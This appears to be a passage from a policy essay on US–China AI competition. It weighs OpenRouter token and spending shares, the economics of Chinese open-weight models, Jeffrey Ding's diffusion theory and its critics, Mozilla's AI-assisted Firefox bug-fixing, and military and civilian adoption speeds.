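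The Chinese models in the top nine had 85 per cent of those nine models' traffic, but 53 per cent of the 210 trillion tokens on the whole service. The share for all Chinese models was higher than 53 per cent, because some of the models outside the top nine were also Chinese.

Other counts point in the same direction. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56 per cent of tokens in August on Vercel, another service that passes developers' requests to many models. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers had 17 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. By January 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models about 700 million times.

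Downloads are a poor measure of use, though. An automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company that downloads a model once can serve it to millions of people. Many of the popular files are also small models poorly suited to difficult work.

OpenRouter's figures are even less complete, because they exclude requests sent directly to a model's developer or through a large cloud company, as well as chatbots and models that companies run on their own machines. OpenRouter handled 3.13 quadrillion tokens in the year to November 2026, while Google alone was processing 1.3 quadrillion a month in October 2025. OpenRouter's users are also unusually likely to compare prices, since the service is largely designed for comparing and switching models.

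Counting tokens also gives extra weight to long, repetitive jobs. In October the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as one from a person. By November agents accounted for 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but 21 per cent of its requests. A company that runs a cheap Chinese model all night can therefore add more tokens to the total than thousands of people asking Claude a question.

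### Where the money goes

Open-weight models handled 78 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in late November, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. Customers therefore paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

Programming is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state website, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 per cent of that spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro, in second place, took 10 per cent. Kimi's share is respectable for a model from a much smaller company, but it does not come close to matching China's lead in tokens.

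American business on OpenRouter also grew while Chinese models made their gains. Total spending on the platform rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Even if closed models had received every dollar in January, spending on them must have grown about sixfold. Chinese models have mostly taken on work that was previously too expensive to give to an AI, along with some that American models would otherwise have done. ifeng's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that OpenRouter attributes 28 per cent of the fall in its average price to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models.

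Large companies probably favour American models more than OpenRouter's users do. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI at $177 billion in 2026, more than four times the 2025 figure. In its survey a year earlier, the firm found that Chinese open-weight models handled only about 1 per cent of businesses' requests to language models. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if businesses are seen to prefer American models. The survey also came before most of the 2026 growth in the use of Chinese models, so their share is probably higher now.

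### What Chinese developers have gained by giving models away

China's open-weight releases are the best available test of the adoption strategy, because their developers had weaker models, fewer chips and little reputation abroad, and put almost no limits on who could use their work. The strategy succeeded in winning users. On OpenRouter, seven of the ten leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and together they account for 83 per cent of the tokens processed by open-weight models.

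Open weights also suit a country that is short of chips. DeepSeek would struggle to find enough computing power to serve the whole world, but when it publishes a model, American and European companies run it on their own hardware. Customers alarmed by the June order can keep a copy that no government can switch off.

That last advantage is also why the strategy earns so little. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to the same model, and 131 companies now serve models through OpenRouter, up from 78 a year ago. They compete mainly on price, and the developer gets nothing from a rival's sales unless the model's licence requires payment. DeepSeek's models account for 46 per cent of open-weight tokens but only 31 per cent of open-weight spending, and some of that money goes to other companies. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required little even of big companies, which had to display the model's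 name if they had over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

Company accounts from 2025 show that two popular Chinese AI developers lost far more than they brought in. MiniMax had $53 million in revenue in the first nine months of that year and lost $512 million. More than 70 per cent of its revenue came from outside China, but most of it came from consumer apps for chatting with characters and making videos. Z.ai had about $27 million in revenue in the first half and lost over ten times as much. Both companies have grown since, but they started far behind American developers with billions in revenue. If revenue pays for the next generation of models, these sales did little to help China catch up.

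American developers lose money too, so losses alone don't make the strategy a failure. Investors may accept losses for years if they expect users to pay later. But easy switching hurts Chinese suppliers too. A programmer who moved from Claude to DeepSeek in an afternoon can move to another free model just as quickly, and a Chinese developer that raises its prices will compete with copies of its own older models.

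This probably explains why some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, two of its largest, and sold access to them through its cloud service. The free models attract developers, some of whom later pay for the stronger ones. ByteDance has always kept its main Doubao models closed. It already reaches hundreds of millions of people through its apps, so it has less need to give a model away to get noticed. As Chinese models approach the frontier, more companies will have models that customers would pay for, and they will give up more revenue by publishing them.

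American companies have begun to use the same method. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the three American models in OpenRouter's top nine in November, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo soon afterwards. Neither company needs to earn much from its model, because people who run Nemotron often need Nvidia's chips, and Amazon can rent out servers to run Ergo. Alibaba can make money from its cloud too, but Moonshot has no chip or cloud business to support its free models.

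Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where most foreign developers find Chinese models. If the deal goes through, the site will belong to the American company with the strongest interest in what hardware those models run on. Nvidia would have little reason to remove them, since anyone who downloads a Chinese model such as Qwen needs chips to run it.

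## Whether a lead in models or a lead in use matters more

By late 2026 American companies still had the strongest models, while Chinese models handled more of the traffic on OpenRouter. Which advantage makes a country more powerful depends mostly on how long it takes to turn a model into something useful. Programmers looking for software flaws have done it in weeks, but economies have usually taken decades to adopt a new technology.

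### Ding's theory and its critics

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) makes the fullest case that a lead in use matters more. Ding thinks general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, matter more to a country's rise than leading sectors, the scholarly term for the newest and fastest-growing industries. Many scholars had assumed that a country rises by dominating those sectors. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses in nearly every industry and makes other inventions more valuable. In Ding's view, the country that spreads it through the most industries gains the most, even if another country invented it.

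*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises Ding's three historical cases before criticising them. In the first industrial revolution, Britain had a large class of mechanics and engineers who brought machinery into many trades. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead because its factories widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics, but American companies used computers across more of the economy, and American productivity boomed in the 1990s.

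Japan is the most useful case because the older theory predicted that it would overtake the United States, and it did not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarizes Ding's explanation that the United States had a much broader pool of software engineers and computer scientists. He argues that such pools determine how fast a technology spreads. Britain built its own pool of skilled workers partly through mechanics' institutes, which gave evening lectures to working people. Ding also compared a larger group of countries and found that those with better software training had adopted computers more widely.

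On this basis he expects the United States to do better than China at spreading AI. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), he recommends training many more engineers and accepting that no country can monopolise AI. He also thinks American officials worry too much about leaks to China and should keep admitting Chinese students.

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure which new technology will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding answers that patents can provide some early evidence, since terms from such a technology appear in many classes of patent. The objection is now weaker for AI, which already has uses in most industries. Drezner's other complaint is harder to answer. If a country's rise begins decades before anyone can see it, politicians have little reason to act, and no result by 2028 could show whether they had acted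 well.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask how to tell in advance which schools and institutions are good. Ding concedes that he cannot specify this, because what succeeded changed over time, from evening lectures to computer science degrees. David Kang doubts the Japanese case because he thinks Japan was too small to overtake the United States and too comfortable to reform its economy, whereas China has four times the American population. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65 per cent. Japan was therefore a serious challenger, but a single case can't show whether slow computerisation or a lack of reform held it back.

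Drezner and colleagues also ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers. Ding's theory relies on a shortage of people who can adapt a technology to each trade. If AI agents can do much of that adapting, the country with the best models may also be able to adopt them fastest.

### Software flaws and a head start of months

Anthropic expects some frontier capabilities to matter almost at once. It argues that if a country's companies develop a new AI capability for finding software flaws, choosing targets or coordinating drones, the government can deploy it "in weeks, not years". It also expects the best models to speed up research on chips, biotechnology, materials and AI itself.

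Firefox is the best-documented example. Its developers fixed an average of 21.5 security bugs a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 60 to 70 fixes in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in April's main release, Firefox 150, and about 37 of those fixed in other releases, which together make up nearly three-quarters of the month's total.

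Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as highly severe, meaning that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Some of the flaws it later disclosed were 15 or 20 years old and had been missed by automated tests. The programmers first built a system that let an older public model, Claude Opus 4.6, write and run its own tests, then replaced that model with Mythos Preview. They kept improving the system throughout, so April's results were not due to the stronger model alone.

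Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The Firefox figures give some idea of the danger, but China would not necessarily have had 180 ways into people's computers, because an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get past a browser's layers of protection. Mozilla did not check how many of the 180 would have worked in a real attack. It also saw in its logs that Mythos had repeatedly tried one promising route and failed because the developers had closed it off earlier.

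The defenders would also have had Opus 4.6, which was already finding serious bugs. But an attacker needs only one combination that works, while defenders must fix every flaw and then wait for users to install the update. A spy who gets into a network during those months may stay there after the flaw is fixed. McGuire's case for a head start of even a few months is therefore convincing for this kind of capability.

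The same case supports Ding in one respect. More than 100 people contributed code to Firefox's repairs, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla says each software project has to build its own version of the system, but changing the model afterwards is trivial. Mozilla benefited from Mythos within weeks because it had already reorganised its work around a weaker model. Attackers have less to reorganise, since a small, skilled team can use a new model without asking a hundred colleagues to change how they work. Ding's long delays therefore probably apply least to offensive hacking.

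### How armed forces take up new technology

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. An expensive innovation that fits existing habits favours rich countries, while a cheap one that requires deep changes favours young or flexible organisations, and established powers can lose from it.

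Aircraft carriers required both money and organisational change. Britain built the first ones, but the Royal Navy used their aircraft largely to support its battleships. The American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers as their main striking force, and most other countries could not afford to follow. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not take it up because it did not suit the way they were organised.

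Training a frontier model is expensive, but an army can buy access to one for much less than the price of a fighter squadron. Horowitz's theory therefore implies that organisation will matter more than money in the military use of commercial AI. In a 2018 article he compared AI to the combustion engine. He expected that if commercial companies led AI's development, it would spread quickly and the first country to have it would gain less. Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) uses the example of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly but slowly, and favour countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology.

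The Pentagon has bought access to commercial AI fairly quickly. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December it opened a website, GenAI.mil, to offer chatbots to about three million military and civilian staff. Under a strategy issued in January 2026, officials were to make new models available within 30 days of their public release, and a new board could waive many internal rules.

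Those orders were necessary because approval had been slow. New software needs a security approval called an authority to operate, which can take many months. Equipment takes far longer. Congress's auditors found in 2025 that major weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years to deliver a first usable version. Replicator, a programme meant to avoid such delays, was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap drones by August 2025 but reportedly delivered hundreds. Politics can also undo adoption. In February 2026, the government ordered agencies to stop using Claude, which was already running on classified networks, and gave the Pentagon six months to replace it.

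China's armed forces are buying commercial AI too. Anthropic says the Chinese military has obtained DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. Researchers at Georgetown University collected 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Of the suppliers that had won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters had no declared state ownership. Reuters found a dozen military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, but it could not confirm that all the products had been built.

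Tenders show what Chinese officers want, which may be well beyond what their units can use. Officers have complained in Chinese military journals about poor data, testing and communications. China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, and corruption inquiries have removed senior commanders, including a former head of equipment purchasing. It is hard to tell from this evidence which country is adopting military AI faster.

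Anthropic's estimate of weeks is plausible for a hacking unit that can use a new model on computers it already has. A drone swarm also needs drones, secure radios, trained operators and commanders who trust it. A seven-month lead in models could easily end before all of these are ready.

### Civilian use in the two countries

Surveys of AI use disagree so much that either the United States or China can claim to be ahead. Microsoft uses activity on devices that run its software to estimate the share of working-age people who use generative AI. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the American share at 28.3 per cent for the second half of 2025, and The Wire China (2026) gives Microsoft's figure for China. China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) compares surveys by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) and the Federal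 Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The remaining figures in the table come from CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using generative AI in 2025, Microsoft | 16.3% | 28.3% |
| People using generative AI in late 2025, CNNIC and St. Louis Fed | 42.8% | 54.6% |
| Respondents using AI, McKinsey, March 2025 | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
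| Organisations using generative AI, SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | 83% | 65% |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

The first two rows differ on how many people use AI, but both show an American lead of about 12 percentage points. The real lead was probably smaller. CNNIC's percentage is a share of the whole population, including children and the elderly, while the St. Louis figure covers only working-age adults. Microsoft counts only selected websites and apps, and its coverage of parts of China is thin, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026).

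China may have caught up since then. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (郑, 2026) reports CNNIC figures showing that China had more than 700 million generative AI users by the middle of 2026, over half its population. By Microsoft's measure, 33.0 per cent of working-age people in the United States used AI by the second quarter, ranking it 21st in the world, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1 per cent and Singapore at 64.3 per cent (IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

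These figures measure access, so a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once in six months can count as much as a programmer who runs agents all day. CNNIC found that 76 per cent of Chinese users ask AI questions and about a third use it for work summaries, minutes or slides, but only 10.8 per cent have used it to write code. American habits look similar. In OpenAI's study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, 49 per cent were questions and 40 per cent were attempts to get work done.

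Companies also tend to have access to AI long before they benefit much from it. In a worldwide McKinsey survey that China Innovation Watch cites, 88 per cent of organisations used AI somewhere, but only 6 per cent were high performers that credited it with more than 5 per cent of their profits. Software is the exception so far. Microsoft counted 83,000 code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026.

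### China's AI Plus programme

China has a national policy for spreading AI through its economy. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose tool for factories, hospitals, schools and government offices more than they want human-level AI. This priority is close to what Ding recommends, although he suspects that decentralised systems are better at building the necessary skills.

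Local governments turn the central targets into orders, according to Harvard D3. The city of Liuzhou, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its machines into local car factories. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, thinks the plan could bring much growth but also social unrest.

The results are hard to judge. The research company IDC found that the share of Chinese industrial companies using AI rose from 9.6 per cent in 2024 to 47.5 per cent in 2025. Yet CNNIC reported in September 2026 that the share of larger manufacturers using it had only just passed 30 per cent. The two may have defined AI or the companies differently. The plan cannot have caused the rise that IDC found, because officials were already citing the 47.5 per cent figure three days after they published the plan. Victor Seow, another of Ding's reviewers, asks who decides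 what counts as successful adoption. This matters in China because local officials have targets to meet.

Robots are easier to count, and China has five times as many in its factories as the United States, but many of them repeat fixed movements and use little AI. The United States is ahead in cloud computing, which makes it easier for companies to start using new models and to update them. CSIS doubts that China has an overall advantage in adoption. American companies probably use AI more in software and office work, and Chinese companies more in manufacturing, but no survey measures how much AI adds to either country's output.

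### How the answer depends on time

Suppose a new model provides one decisive capability, such as a much better way of breaking into networks. How long the leader has that capability to itself depends on how quickly each side can put it to use:

period of sole use = lead in models + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time

If the leader's models are seven months ahead and both sides need two months to field a capability, the leader alone has it for seven months. A restriction that adds four months to the lead extends this to 11. Now suppose the leader's armed forces need 18 months and the rival's need 12. The leader then has the capability alone for one month, or five with the restriction. If faster approval cut the leader's fielding time to six months, it would have the capability alone for 13 months even without the restriction. Faster approval would thus add 12 months, three times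 as much as the restriction. If the leader needs 18 months and the rival needs only two, the rival will be using the capability nine months before the leader, despite having had weaker models.

When the gains from AI come gradually, adopting it faster can matter more than starting first. If AI raises a country's output by 20 per cent over 20 years, at a steady pace, as companies reorganise their work, a seven-month head start keeps that country about 0.6 percentage points ahead. A country that completes the same change in 15 years will, after those 15 years, be five points ahead of one that takes 20. On these assumptions, faster adoption matters about eight times as much as the head start. Restricting access to finished models would do little to change that result, though a chip shortage might.

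Anthropic and Ding rely on different timetables. Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and military power by 2028. Ding expects a "diffusion marathon" that lasts for decades, as he says in *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview with the South China Morning Post.

The speed of early adoption is a reason to doubt that AI will take as long as electricity did. Three years after generative AI reached the mass market, 54.6 per cent of American adults used it, compared with 30.1 per cent for the internet and 19.7 per cent for the personal computer at the same stage. But trying a free chatbot is much easier than redesigning a factory, so these figures are weak evidence of when the larger gains will arrive. The short timetable is already convincing for software flaws. For the economy as a whole, more evidence still supports the long one, though AI agents that can reorganise work themselves would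 shorten it.

Several observations would strengthen the case for a lead in models:

- An army uses a new model in operations within weeks and achieves something that a rival with a slightly older model cannot.
- Companies with the newest models pull ahead of similar companies that use models from a year earlier.
- AI agents do most of the work of fitting AI to each business, so that countries short of engineers adopt it quickly as long as they have the best models.

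Ding's view would gain support if cheap, year-old models delivered most of the benefits once companies had reorganised, and if productivity rose fastest in countries with many trained engineers, whether or not they had a frontier laboratory. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates will be a useful test because so many of their people already use AI. If their productivity grows no faster than that of similar countries over the next few years, then high rates of access are a poor guide to useful adoption.

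Firefox may provide an earlier test. Mozilla does not think it has found all of the browser's hidden flaws yet. If each new model exposes hundreds of serious bugs that the previous one missed, whoever has the best model will keep gaining a dangerous advantage every few months. If the bugs in well-maintained programs start to run out, a lead in models will matter less for those programs, and most of the risk will fall on organisations that are slow to install fixes.
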